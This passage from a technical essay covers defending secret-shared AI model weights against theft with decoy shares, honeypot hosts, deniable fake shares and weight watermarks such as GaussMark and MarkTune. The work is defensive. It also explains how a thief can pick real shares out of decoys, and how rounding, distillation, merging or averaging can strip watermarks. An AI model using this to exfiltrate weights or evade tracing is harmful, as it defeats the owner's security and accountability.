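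CISA's starting suggestions are close to the devices above. As Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*, they include fake administrator credentials and a bogus spreadsheet in a monitored network folder. The agency also recommends breadcrumbs, such as a saved connection or a line in a configuration file, which lead the intruder to the decoy. It wants each trap to be distinct from normal behaviour, visible to the organisation's existing monitoring, and tied to a clear response procedure. It also warns that a decoy must not give an attacker a way into real systems. If someone configures the fake account on host B carelessly, for example, the thief gets a working login to the machine that holds the second share.

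CISA's advice is aimed at masqueraders, intruders who use legitimate credentials and a system's own tools and so look like ordinary staff. Much of it relies on software that the defender already runs on its own machines, which is reasonable for a water company but less reasonable for a developer that doubts the people who run those machines.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also tested decoys and, in a line Zeltser quotes, saw "a compelling case for increasing the use of cyber deception". Zeltser has long favoured decoys but doubts that they will become standard this time either. He hasn't seen any major security framework, contract or insurance policy require them, so they compete for attention with compulsory measures. They also need upkeep. In 2018 an analyst at the research firm Forrester explained companies' lukewarm response by saying that "it's just something else on their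 network that they have to deal with". Larger companies have since bought most of the specialist vendors and built decoys into other products. In Zeltser's experience, the exceptions to this weak uptake have been organisations with mature security programmes and deployments that cost very little.

A developer with three weight hosts could fall under both exceptions. It has only a few machines to cover, and it already has to visit each of them whenever it re-splits the weights, so it can change the planted keys at the same time. The fake login to host B takes the most negotiation, because someone at host B has to create the account and so knows it is a trap. The backup key is easier because the developer can include it in the configuration it sends to host A, and the only other company involved is a cloud provider that doesn't know what the empty account is for.

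## Would a decoy share raise an alarm or only slow the thief down?

A planted login raises an alarm because the thief has to try it on someone else's server. But a thief can try a decoy share, a file that looks like a share of the weights but isn't one, on their own computer, where nobody can see. Suppose hosts A and B each keep their real share in a folder with 99 files of random numbers, all the same size. A real share is just as random, so no analysis of host A's files alone can pick it out. However, a thief with both folders can add files from A to files from B and tell from the sums which ones were real.

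There appears to be no published scheme that hides shares of model weights among decoys. The calculations below follow from the arithmetic of secret sharing, and the relevant published research is about related problems, such as encrypted messages and office documents.

### Testing 10,000 pairs

With 100 files from each host, the thief has 10,000 possible pairs, and only one of them gives the model. The thief can recognise the right pair because weights are small numbers. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 100 and the thief knows that every weight lies between 0 and 9. The table shows the first entry of three files from each host and the sum for each pair.

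| | File B1: 26 | File B2: 59 | File B3: 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File A1: 81 | 7 | 40 | 71 |
| File A2: 14 | 40 | 73 | 4 |
| File A3: 67 | 93 | 26 | 57 |

Two pairs add up to a possible weight: A1 with B1, and A2 with B3. One of them does so by chance, since the sum of a wrong pair is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 and has a one in ten chance of being a possible weight. The thief therefore checks the second entry in each share. If the second entries of A1 and B1 are 35 and 68, they add up to 3 modulo 100, which is also a possible weight. If those of A2 and B3 are 52 and 71, they add up to 23, which is not a possible weight, so that pair is wrong.

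Real systems make the test far sharper. Suppose the entries have 64 bits, every weight lies between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each weight by 2⁴⁰ before rounding it. The weights then occupy about 2⁴¹ of the 2⁶⁴ possible values. A wrong pair passes on one entry with probability 2⁻²³, about 1 in 8 million, and on two entries with probability 2⁻⁴⁶, about 1 in 70 trillion. With N files at each of t hosts, the expected number of wrong combinations that pass on k entries is

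(Nᵗ − 1) × (R/M)ᵏ,

where R is the number of values a weight can take and M is the number of values an entry can take. For 10,000 pairs and two entries, this comes to about 1 in 7 billion. The thief needs only the first 16 bytes of each file, and a laptop can test all the pairs in less than a millisecond.

Decoy shares burden the defender far more than the thief. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) gives the size of the open-weight model Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. One share of a model that size takes up about 22 terabytes, so 100 files would fill 2.2 petabytes on each host. The thief needs only 1,600 bytes from each host to find the real pair.

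Requiring more hosts makes the search longer. With 100 files at each of five hosts there are 10 billion combinations, which a laptop can work through in minutes. With ten hosts there are 10²⁰, too many to try one by one. The thief could instead calculate the 10 billion possible sums for five of the hosts, do the same for the other five and look for pairs that fit together, which would take a large server. Ten hosts would also make the model even slower to run.

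The developer could try to weaken the test by storing each weight as one of 256 values and splitting it modulo 256, so that every sum is a valid weight. But trained weights mostly lie close to zero, whereas the sums from a wrong pair are spread evenly across the 256 values. If half of the real weights fall within the middle 32 values, 200 entries from the real pair give about 100 sums in that band. A wrong pair gives about 25, and none of the wrong pairs is likely to reach even 60. The thief can therefore still identify the real pair, but needs 200 bytes of each file instead of 16.

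Decoys work better when checking each one takes the attacker effort. *RedHerring*, a defence in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), plants decoys in source code to mislead AI agents that search for security flaws. An agent warned that the code might contain decoys still confirmed 37% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same warning but no decoys. The agent facing decoys used about 30% of its output on them, because it had to investigate a suspected flaw before dismissing it.

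The cost of checking is also central to *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026), an economic model of fake access keys. If an intruder can check keys accurately and without setting off an alert, but only at great cost, the defender loses nothing. At intermediate costs, the defender may have to use fewer decoys among the keys it wants the intruder to try, and the intruder benefits from being able to check even if they never do. The pair test is silent and takes almost no effort. A thief who adds up the wrong shares also sets off no alarm, unlike an intruder who uses a fake key in Gans's model.

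### What the decoys cost a thief at one host

A thief who has only host A's files can't run the test. In *Fully Anonymous Secret Sharing*, Bishop, Green and colleagues (2025) study schemes in which a set of shares too small to recover the secret doesn't reveal even whether the shares came from the same sharing. They note that uniform and independent shares, like host A's 100 files, meet this condition. The paper also gives methods for recovering many secrets from a mixture of their shares, so cryptographers have treated the ability to sort mixed shares as a useful feature.

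The decoys therefore cause some trouble for a masquerader who breaks into host A before host B. If they copy one file at random, they have a 1% chance of taking the real share. At a gigabyte per second, copying one share of a Kimi-sized model takes about six hours, and copying all 100 files takes 26 days. If the developer re-splits the weights every month, a masquerader who copies every file has hardly any time left to reach host B.

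A patient thief can copy 16 bytes from every file on host A, do the same on host B, find the matching pair on a laptop and then go back for the two full files. The decoys force the thief to make one more visit to host A, which is another chance to catch them. Sampling the folder also means opening 99 files that nobody has a reason to open, so a monitor on host A could raise an alarm. A single folder of random numbers would allow the same alarm and take up much less space. Host A's administrator can avoid the decoys because they can see which file the serving program loads.

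*Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration* (Skillicorn, Li and Chen, 2018) proposes surrounding each sensitive document with automatically generated fakes, perhaps thousands of them, solely to delay an attacker. The paper states that the fakes are not traps. An attacker must either copy everything or work out which document is real while still inside the system.

Their system can't identify the real document on its own either, because it splits that information with the user. Each holds one point on a line, as in Shamir's scheme, and the two points together give a secret that leads to the real file. A wrong point leads to some other file. After each save, the system shuffles the file names and changes its own point to match, so the user can keep the same one. It also makes trivial changes to the fakes at random intervals, some after the user's last save, so that the real document doesn't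 have the latest date.

One author built the fake documents and another tried to detect them. The fakes were meant to share about 70% of their words with the original, and the system replaced other words with synonyms, antonyms or associated words, producing phrases such as "damage lack if ordered to do extremely". A person would spot such phrases at once. Detecting the fakes with software was harder, although one method that compares the words in all the documents tended to place the real one away from the cluster of fakes. Skillicorn and colleagues argue that an attacker who has to run such an analysis inside the system may reveal themselves by doing so.

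A weight thief doesn't have to stay in the system to tell the real share from the decoys, because a few bytes from each file are enough. It is also hard to hide the real share from the host. In the document scheme, the system can identify the real file only while a user is working on it, but a host that serves a model works on its share all day. The scheme would suit a backup share better, which a program might read only once a year.

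### Making every guess look right

The pair test fails only if wrong pairs also produce something convincing. *Honey Encryption* (Juels and Ristenpart, 2014) describes a way to achieve this for password-encrypted messages. Normally, a thief who steals such a message can try millions of passwords and stop when the result makes sense. With honey encryption, wrong passwords also produce plausible messages, so the thief doesn't know when to stop.

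The method needs an encoder that turns messages into random-looking numbers, called seeds, and a decoder that turns any seed back into a message. Suppose the message is either yes or no, and everyone expects yes 70% of the time. Seeds 0 to 69 then stand for yes, and 70 to 99 for no. To send yes, the sender picks a random yes seed, say 41, and adds a secret key, say 81, which gives 22 modulo 100. The recipient subtracts 81, gets 41 and reads yes. A thief who guesses that the key is 30 gets 92, which means no. If the thief tries all 100 keys, 70 of them give yes and 30 give no, which matches what the thief already expected.

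Practical schemes use a standard cipher instead of addition, as *How Much Does GenoGuard Really "Guard"?* (2019) explains in its analysis of a system that protects genomes this way. However, adding a random key to the seed is the same as splitting the seed into two shares, so a developer could use the same encoder to make every wrong pair of shares look right.

The developer doesn't need an encoder if the secret is itself a random number. Suppose it keeps a backup of the weights in a cloud store that opens only with a random 128-bit key. It splits the key between hosts A and B and gives each host 99 decoy pieces as well. The developer only has to remember the positions of the two real pieces. All 10,000 sums are equally plausible keys, so a thief with every file from both hosts has to try them on the store. The first attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a wrong key raises an alarm.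 The store serves as the honeychecker, as Juels says of any service that checks passwords taken from a vault protected by honey encryption. No program uses the pieces, so the hosts' administrators can't learn which ones are real by watching a program run.

This hypothetical design protects a stored copy of the weights, not the model the hosts are running. It also puts all the weights in one place and relies on a company to stop anyone from bypassing the key. A thief who obtained the encrypted backup itself could try all 10,000 keys on their own computer without setting off an alarm.

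For the weights themselves, the decoder would have to turn any random seed into a convincing language model. It could easily produce numbers that cluster near zero as real weights do, and these would pass the pair test, but a model made of them would output nonsense. *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020), a survey, identifies the encoder as the main obstacle to using honey encryption for complicated structured data. It cites an efficient encoder for genomes, but geneticists have good statistics on how human genomes vary, and nobody has comparable statistics for the trillions of weights that make a language model work.

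Even with a perfect encoder, a thief could identify the real model if the developer sells access to it. The thief can put the same questions to the public service and to each candidate model, and keep the candidate whose answers match. Jaeger, Ristenpart and Tang (2016) prove a similar result in *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security*, showing that an attacker with unlimited computing power can always recover the message if they also have some encryptions of messages they already know.

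### Decoys that combine into a working model

A developer may only need to split one complete decoy model and store its shares beside the real ones, rather than make every wrong pair look right. Suppose a real weight of 37 is the sum, modulo 100, of 81 at host A and 56 at host B, and the decoy model has a 12 in the same place, split into 64 and 48. Each host then holds two files instead of 100. A thief who tests the four pairs finds two that produce a working model, but can't tell from the arithmetic which one the developer sells.

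*False-Bottom Encryption* uses secret sharing to build deniable encryption, which lets someone who is forced to decrypt a message reveal a harmless one instead. The scheme does not use honey encryption's encoder.

The decoy model needs fresh shares on both hosts. To save space, the developer might use the 81 at host A for both models and add a 31 at host B, since 81 and 31 also make 12. Host B's administrator could then subtract 31 from 56 and get 25, the difference between the real weight and the decoy weight, without access to host A. If the decoy were a public model, the administrator could download it, add the differences and recover the real weights. With fresh shares, the differences between host B's two files are random.

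The main drawback is that the thief gets to keep the decoy model. If it is clearly worse than the real model, the thief can run both and choose the better one, but if it is nearly as good, the developer has given away a model close to its best. The developer could reduce this problem by using an open-weight model, which the thief could have downloaded anyway. Russinovich says that the largest of these approach the strongest proprietary systems. The developer could train the model a little further to disguise it and, if it is smaller than the real one, pad the file with zeros, because a share of zero looks as random as any other. The thief would see the zeros, and might recognise the architecture, only after pooling the shares and obtaining the decoy.

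Researchers have also built single models that work in two ways. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) train a model whose full abilities appear only after someone rearranges about 5% of its parameters according to a secret key. Without the key, it works as an ordinary but less capable model. In one test, the version with the key learned to follow instructions and won over 85% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, while the version without it won about 15%. The idea comes from earlier work on smuggling models. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020) describes a spy who hides a stolen model inside a harmless one, and *Steganography of Steganographic Networks* (2023) also disguises a secret model as one that performs an ordinary task.

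El Feghali and colleagues designed their method for models that a developer publishes, but it would also fit secret sharing well. Each host could store its share in the arrangement that gives the inferior model, then use the key to rearrange it when the serving program starts, without exchanging messages with the other hosts. A thief who copied only the stored files and pooled them would get the inferior model, and might not realise that a better one existed. But each host's program would need the key, so an administrator could copy that too. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the key would take up only about 266 kilobytes.

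The developer also has to train the model this way from the start, because rearranging an ordinary model's parameters destroys it. This training takes at least 5% more computation. El Feghali and colleagues tested only models of 180 million and 650 million parameters. In the smaller one, memorised facts stayed hidden until an attacker had more than 90% of the key. However, the sizes of the weights partly revealed which parameters the key moves, and the paper doesn't prove that a determined attacker couldn't work out the rest.

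Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* suggests making a decoy unreliable instead of weak. Its method trains open-weight models to give fluent answers with serious errors once someone has removed their safety restrictions. The attacker still gets some correct answers but can't easily tell which ones they are. Comparing many answers to the same question recovers some of the correct content, much more from some models than from others. The method assumes that no clean version of the model is public, but a weight thief who can question the developer's service has something close to one. If the thief published an unreliable decoy, people who had no part in the theft might trust it.

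A decoy model can raise an alarm if it turns up where the developer can find it. The developer never offers it to anyone, so a copy on a download site or behind a competitor's service is strong evidence that someone pooled the decoy shares, provided that a mark in the model distinguishes it from similar ones. No other kind of decoy share can reveal the pooling itself. But weights don't contact the developer, as Russinovich notes, so a thief who runs the decoy privately triggers no alarm. The developer could train the decoy to visit a unique web address when someone runs it as an agent with internet access, much like a beacon in a document. A thief could prevent this by keeping the model offline, and there appears to be no published test of the method.

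### When a host hands over a fake

A host's staff might also use fake shares, for instance if a government or a criminal gang tried to force them to hand over the real ones. *Deniable Secret Sharing* (Canetti, Damgård and colleagues, 2025) studies how the holders of shares can produce fakes that lead to a false secret of their choice. Its strongest goal, fake hiding, is that someone who sees a complete set of shares can't tell whether any are fake.

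The threshold example from earlier shows what this requires. The secret was 37, any two of three hosts could recover it, and hosts A, B and C held 82, 26 and 71 modulo 101. Suppose a gang has stolen C's 71 and threatens A and B. To make the secret look like 12, A and B first use their real shares to work out that C holds 71. They then draw a new line that starts at 12 and passes through 71 at position 3. Its heights at positions 1 and 2 are 99 and 85, so A hands over 99 and B hands over 85. All three of the gang's shares lie on this line, so any two of them give 12.

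If host B acted alone, it wouldn't know the other shares, so if it made up a number, the three points would almost certainly not lie on a single line. The gang would also have two real shares, from A and C, which are enough to recover 37. Canetti and colleagues prove fake hiding for a scheme based on Shamir's when there are enough fakers to recover the secret and the attacker sees too few real shares to recover it. With a much heavier cryptographic tool, a smaller group of fakers can achieve fake hiding if they are still more than half of all the holders. A minority never can, even if its members coordinate.

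The paper also considers a weaker goal, faker anonymity, in which the attacker may realise that some shares are fake but can't tell which. If the fakers don't coordinate, even this is impossible in a scheme that doesn't need every share to recover the secret, at least when only some of the holders fake. A developer that prepares decoys in advance can coordinate them because it made all the shares. It could give each host a matching fake to surrender under threat. The host's staff would know that someone had demanded the share and could call the developer, which is a better alarm than anything in the file. But the plan depends on staff who want to protect the model, because an administrator who is selling the share will hand over the real one.

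### Servers with useless shares

The remaining proposal puts the alarm on the machine instead of in the file. In most secret sharing, everyone knows which groups of holders can recover the secret, so an attacker knows which servers to target. *Access Structure Hiding Secret Sharing from Novel Set Systems and Vector Families* (2020) introduced a scheme that hides these groups until one of them assembles. *Extremal Set Theory and LWE Based Access Structure Hiding Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Sehrawat, Yeo and Desmedt, 2020) extended it to every choice of groups except absurd ones in which adding a member stops a group from recovering the secret.

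In their example, Alice gives ten relatives a share each, but only certain combinations of relatives can open a will, such as Rob with Eve or Bob with Tom and Catherine. Relatives she trusts less get shares that look just as good, so they can't tell from their shares that nobody needs their help.

Sehrawat and colleagues suggest using some servers as honeypots. The dealer gives every server a legitimate share of a secret, such as an encryption key, but leaves some servers out of all the smallest groups that can recover it. Any group that can recover the secret with those servers' shares can also recover it without them, so the dealer can expose those servers to attackers and watch what the attackers do. According to Sehrawat and colleagues, nobody can identify the honeypots until someone recovers the secret.

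The scheme is impractical for the weights themselves. Its largest share grows roughly as 2ˡ/√(πl/2), where l is the number of servers. For ten servers this factor is about 260, before counting the formula's other terms, and an ordinary share of a large model takes up terabytes. The growth doesn't matter much for an encryption key, because the key is so small.

A developer could get most of the benefit without the new cryptography by setting up a server called "host D", putting a file of random numbers on it and monitoring every login. A masquerader with host A's share would have good reason to break in, and the developer would know as soon as they did. The masquerader would have to copy some of the file and run the pair test to discover that it was useless. No host could delete the login record, because the developer runs the server. The decoy share only has to keep host D plausible while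 the masquerader looks around, and random numbers do that as well as a legitimate share.

The server is harder to disguise than the file. Sehrawat and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often recognise honeypots, and Gans cites a 2018 study that identified 7,605 honeypots on the internet. Host D would also have to appear to help run the model, or an intruder on host A could see that host A never sends it any messages. The disguise would be easier if the developer presented host D as a place for backup shares. The administrators of hosts A and B would not need to visit it, because they already have both the shares they need.

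## How could altered shares show which storage was copied?

The administrators of hosts A and B can exchange their shares without opening a decoy or trying a planted login, but they have to copy the genuine shares to do so. A developer could therefore make a small secret change to each genuine share and look for traces of it in any suspicious model that turns up later. This is a canary trap, in which someone gives each suspect a different version of some information and sees which version leaks. Film studios do this with marked copies of films.

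A marked share raises no alarm when someone copies or pools it. It helps only once the developer has the suspect model's weights, or at least some text the model has written. But it works even against people who know the system well. An administrator can see which file the serving program loads, but that file contains the mark, and the mark can't be seen because adding a fixed amount to a share, modulo 100 or any other modulus, leaves it as random as before.

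The method depends on a model with slightly wrong weights giving almost the same answers, whereas a cryptographic key with one wrong digit is useless. Marks can therefore work against thieves who have enough shares to reconstruct the weights. Traceable secret sharing, a cryptographic method for identifying the source of leaked shares, doesn't cover these thieves because, as *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (Qiao, Long and colleagues, 2026) explains, it assumes a coalition too small to recover the secret.

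### Additive shares: which sharing leaked

In the earlier example, hosts A and B hold 81 and 56, which add up to a weight of 37 modulo 100. If the developer adds 1 to host A's share, a thief who pools the shares gets 82 + 56, or 38. If the developer adds 1 to host B's share instead, the thief gets 81 + 57, which is also 38. In general, if the developer adds dᵢ to share i of a weight W, pooling all t shares gives

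W + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₜ.

Only the total of the developer's changes survives in the recovered weight, so no one can tell from it which host's share the developer changed. Adding that total to the weight before splitting it would give the same result.

Whoever recovered the model must have obtained a share from every host, and the mark can show which split of the weights those shares came from. If the developer re-splits the weights every month and uses a different mark each time, a model with the March mark must come from shares that the hosts stored in March. A developer with two groups of hosts, say one in Germany and one in Canada, can also give each group its own mark. The developer then knows which machines and which month to investigate, though not which person copied the files.

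A real mark would cover millions or billions of weights. The developer could add a small amount to some and subtract it from others, following a secret random pattern. The thief recovers only the marked weights and, without the originals, can't tell how much of each number is the mark.

Additive shares have no built-in redundancy, so the marks don't make them inconsistent with one another. If the hosts check their shares against authentication codes from the developer, the developer can compute those codes after adding the marks.

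### Threshold shares: which hosts the thief copied

When any two of three hosts can recover the model, it makes sense to ask which two the thief used. In the earlier example, hosts A, B and C held 82, 26 and 71, the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 of a line that starts at the secret weight, 37, modulo 101. At position x, the height is W + bx, where b is the slope. Twice A's share minus B's share therefore gives

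2(W + b) − (W + 2b) = W.

The other pairs multiply their shares, and therefore the marks, by different amounts. Suppose the developer adds 2 to A's share and to B's, and leaves C's unchanged. The hosts now hold 84, 28 and 71.

| Shares the thief pools | Recovered weight | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | W + 2d₁ − d₂ | 39 |
| A and C | W + (3d₁ − d₃)/2 | 40 |
| B and C | W + 3d₂ − 2d₃ | 43 |

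The error in the weight now identifies the pair, hosts A and B. A single error of 2 could have another cause, but the errors across many weights follow a pattern that only these two hosts together could have produced.

The marks should be even numbers because the second formula divides by 2. If A's mark were 1 and C's were 0, the error would be 3/2. In arithmetic modulo 101, 3 divided by 2 is 52, because 2 × 52 = 104, which leaves a remainder of 3. The thief would recover 89 instead of 37, and so would hosts A and C whenever they ran the model together. Marks of 2, 4 and 6 would also fail, because they lie on a line that starts at zero. They only change the slope, so every pair recovers exactly 37.

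A thief with all three shares can detect the marks. The shares of an unmarked weight lie on one line, so A's share minus twice B's plus C's is zero. With the marked shares, the result is 99, or −2. The thief then knows that someone altered the shares, but not how much each one changed. The thief can average the three recovered models or blend them in other proportions. But any blend that gives the right weight, apart from the small errors, must use at least two shares, so it keeps at least two hosts' marks. Three thieves could protect one of themselves by leaving out the share from that thief's host.

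The same inconsistency can disrupt the service. Some protocols compare the three shares to catch a host that sends false values, and these protocols would reject marked shares. The developer could set the protocol to accept small differences, but then a dishonest host could make small changes undetected.

One way to avoid this is to give each pair of hosts its own additive sharing. Host A would store one file for working with B and another for working with C, and each pair's model would have its own mark. No three shares would then need to lie on a line. This takes more storage, since each host stores two files instead of one when there are three hosts, and nine when there are ten.

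### Reading the mark from the weights

If the stolen model appears on a download site, the developer can subtract its original weights from the suspect model's and compare the differences with each mark it has used. The table shows eight weights, with marks for March and April. In this example, the thief pooled the March shares and then altered the model slightly.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
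|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March mark | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| April mark | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Suspect minus original | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The developer multiplies each difference by the mark above it and adds up the results. The total is 8 for March and −2 for April. March looks more likely, but eight weights are too few to prove much. The differences are typically about 2 in size, so chance alone would produce totals of around 2 × √8, or 5.7.

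More weights make the test far stronger because the mark's contribution grows with the number of weights, N, while the random part grows only with its square root. Measured in standard deviations of the random part, the expected score is

√N × (size of the mark / size of the other noise).

With a billion weights and a mark one thousandth the size of the other noise, the correct mark would score about 32 standard deviations. A wrong mark would score above 8 less than once in a thousand trillion tries, so the developer could test a million marks with almost no chance of a false match.

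With three threshold shares, the developer can test for each host's mark separately. If all three marks are that size and have unrelated patterns, the expected scores are as follows.

| Shares the thief pooled | Score for A's mark | Score for B's mark | Score for C's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 63 | −32 | 0 |
| A and C | 47 | 0 | −16 |
| B and C | 0 | 95 | −63 |

The test works even if the thief's changes aren't random, because the developer chose the marks at random. Changes made without knowledge of a mark are therefore as likely to agree with it as to disagree. But a thief can defeat the test in several ways.

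A thief can remove very small marks by rounding. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format whose possible values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. If the original weights were in that format and the mark changes each one by only 0.000001, rounding every recovered weight to the nearest possible value restores the exact original. The mark must therefore be large enough to move many weights to a different 16-bit value.

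A thief can also reorder the model's internal units, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers. Simply subtracting the original weights from the stolen ones would then no longer isolate the alterations. This is probably only a nuisance, though, because the developer can match the units to those in the original by their nearly identical weights.

Distillation is harder to deal with because the thief trains a new model, with different weights, to imitate the stolen one. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for tracing leaked copies of small classifiers, and reports that distillation erased every tested mark that was stored in the weights.

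### Reading the mark from text

A thief who sells access to the model or uses it privately has no reason to publish the weights, so the developer may have only text the model generated. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) shows how to detect a change to the weights from text alone. The change consists of adding random numbers to the weights, so a developer could make it by altering the shares, though nobody seems to have tried the method on secret-shared weights.

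GaussMark adds noise from a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, to a single matrix of the model. The noise, ξ, serves as the secret key. To test a text y, the developer uses the original, unmarked model to calculate the gradient g, which lists how much a small increase in each weight of that matrix would raise the probability of the text. If the marked model wrote the text, the noise should on average have pushed the weights in directions that make this text more likely. The developer therefore multiplies each entry of the noise by the matching entry of the gradient, adds up the results and scales the total:

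ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖).

Here ⟨ξ, g⟩ is the sum of the products and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If the text is unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, whether a person or another model wrote the text. A threshold of 2.33 therefore wrongly flags 1% of unrelated texts, and a threshold of 3.72 flags one in 10,000. Being able to set the false-positive rate exactly matters when the result may lead to an accusation.

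The test needs only the text, the key and the original model, not the prompt. It suits a developer whose original weights are secret, because if they were public, a thief could subtract them from the stolen weights and find the noise.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) measures how often the test succeeds on 200-token texts. It also introduces an extension of the same name, which starts with weaker noise and then trains the model to write text with a higher ψ while keeping its quality. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, with perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower is better.

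| Model and task | No mark | GaussMark | MarkTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, news | (4.92) | 78.8% (5.16) | 96.4% (5.04) |
| Qwen3-4B, long answers | (2.67) | 73.4% (2.83) | 94.2% (2.78) |
| Llama 2 7B, news | (6.55) | 71.2% (6.78) | 98.2% (6.75) |
| Llama 2 7B, long answers | (7.86) | 62.2% (8.13) | 93.0% (8.19) |

The change has a small effect on quality. On grade-school mathematics problems, Block and colleagues found that GaussMark lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.0% to 61.1% and slightly raised the scores of two other models, all within the margin of error. They chose the matrix and noise level for each model partly by checking that such scores did not fall. Zhao and colleagues found a clearer loss on programming tasks. In their tests, the noise was at least as large as the matrix's original values, which is a substantial change, though it affects only one matrix among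 hundreds.

A developer using three threshold shares would have to account for how combining shares amplifies their marks. If each host's mark is noise of the same size, the model recovered from hosts B and C contains 3.6 times as much noise as a single mark. The developer would have to make the marks small enough for that model to still work well, which would leave fainter marks in the models recovered from the other pairs.

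MarkTune suits additive sharing better than threshold sharing. With additive sharing, the developer can train a separate marked model for each sharing and then split it. Training took about eight hours on four high-end processors for the 4-billion-parameter model, which is reasonable once a month for a small model but could be expensive for a large one. With threshold sharing, the developer can't train three separate models for the pairs because their errors aren't independent. The error for A and C is always three quarters of the error for A and B plus a quarter of the error for B and C. In the example above, that is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.

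### How much text does the developer need?

One short text is rarely enough to choose among many marks. A developer that re-splits the weights every month for three years has 36 marks to test. At a 1% false-positive rate per mark, an unrelated text has about a 30% chance of matching at least one, so the developer needs a stricter threshold. At one false positive in 10,000, GaussMark detected only 48.4% of the marked news texts from Qwen3-4B, while MarkTune detected 80%.

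The marks don't seem to interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues tested text from a MarkTune model against ten wrong keys at the 1% threshold, and each key matched between 0.8% and 1.4% of the texts, about the rate expected by chance.

A developer investigating a suspicious service can ask it thousands of questions, add up the gradients for all the answers, and treat them as one long text. The score for unrelated text still follows a standard normal distribution. In the MarkTune results, detection rose with text length, from 41.4% for 50 tokens to 96.4% for 200 and about 99% for 400.

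Identifying a pair of hosts takes more text than detecting a theft. A typical 200-token text from Qwen3-4B, watermarked with GaussMark, scored about 3.7. If hosts A and B were the source, the same text would score about 3.1 against the pattern for A and C, because A's mark makes up most of both patterns. The developer could be fairly confident that host A was involved long before it knew whether the other host was B or C.

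Predictable text is also harder to test. Block and colleagues had more difficulty with Phi-3.5-mini, whose output is less varied than that of the other two models.

A more basic difficulty is that the developer's own service runs on the marked shares, so its customers' text carries the same mark as text from a stolen copy. If a rival website's answers have the March mark, it may be running a stolen model, or it may have passed its visitors' questions to the developer's service in March and returned the answers.

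Once the hosts switch to the April shares, the developer's service stops producing text with the March mark, so if the website answers a new question in September with text that has the March mark, the answer can't have come from the current service. But the website may have trained its own model on answers it bought in March. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked Llama 2 7B to imitate the output probabilities of a marked one, and the test still detected 91.6% of the new model's texts, compared with 98.2% for the original. Most services don't reveal full output probabilities, so a customer's imitation might carry a weaker mark, but the developer couldn't rule out imitation. Examining the website model's weights would largely resolve this uncertainty, because an imitation doesn't have the original's weights.

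Theft of backup shares is easier to identify if the developer marks them differently from the shares in daily use, because no legitimate text then carries the backup mark.

### Changes after the theft

Most people who use a stolen model will alter it, if only to make it cheaper to run. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, has little effect on GaussMark detection. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports detecting 84.6% of texts from a marked Llama 2 7B before quantization, and 85.4% and 84.2% after two common forms of it.

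Further training damages the mark more. After Bakshi and colleagues trained the marked model to follow instructions, the test detected 77.5% of its news texts but only 30.1% of its answers to instructions. This is bad for the developer, because a service built on a stolen model would mostly produce answers to instructions. OpenStamp, the researchers' own method, detected all the news texts and 69.9% of the answers. It makes certain words more likely in certain contexts by adding a matrix to the model's last layer. A developer could add that matrix before splitting the weights, but OpenStamp lacks GaussMark's exact control of false positives, so a detection is weaker evidence against a suspect.

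OpenStamp also survives paraphrasing better than GaussMark. After another model paraphrased the texts from Llama 2 7B, the test still detected 90.7% of those marked with OpenStamp, compared with 55.0% of those marked with GaussMark.

Training can remove a mark even if the thief doesn't know it is there. Zhao and colleagues added strong GaussMark noise to a model and then trained it on ordinary web text. After 1,000 steps, detection had fallen from 97.0% to 72.6%, and the quality of the model's text had improved because the training partly repaired the damage from the noise. However, a thief who does this can't check whether the mark is gone.

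Some marks are even easier to remove. One method that predates *GaussMark* adds an extra layer for its noise, and *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) points out that a user can disable that layer. *GaussMark* instead changes a matrix that the model already has.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) warn that this greatly weakens marks stored in the weights. Zhao and colleagues detected 96.4% of the texts from a MarkTune model, but only 58.4% after merging it in equal parts with another model. To help a mark survive, Scharff and colleagues propose repeatedly merging the model with its unmarked original during training and adjusting it so that the merged version still shows the mark. For a different type of mark, this improved detection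 by an average of 25 percentage points after one common type of merging.

A thief who steals a secret model normally has no unmarked copy to merge it with, but may have two copies with different marks.

### Combining differently marked copies

Suppose the same administrators pool the shares in March and again in June, then average the two models. Each month's mark is now half as strong. If the developer obtains the averaged weights, a score that would have been 32 for one month becomes about 16 for each of the two months, and the test identifies both. Averaging ten months' copies would lower each score to about 3, too low to stand out among many candidates unless the marks were stronger to begin with. Averaging helps the thieves more if the developer has only text from the model. Halving the mark would reduce a typical GaussMark score from 3.7 to about 1.8, below even the 1% threshold, so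 the developer would need to collect more text.

Researchers call this problem collusion and have studied it mainly for models that an owner gives to several recipients. *DeepMarks*, an early system, gave each recipient's copy a code meant to withstand collusion. Karim and colleagues criticise it for assuming that the owner can read the code without errors and for offering no limit on false accusations for groups of any size. In their tests, a system of the same family accused innocent recipients.

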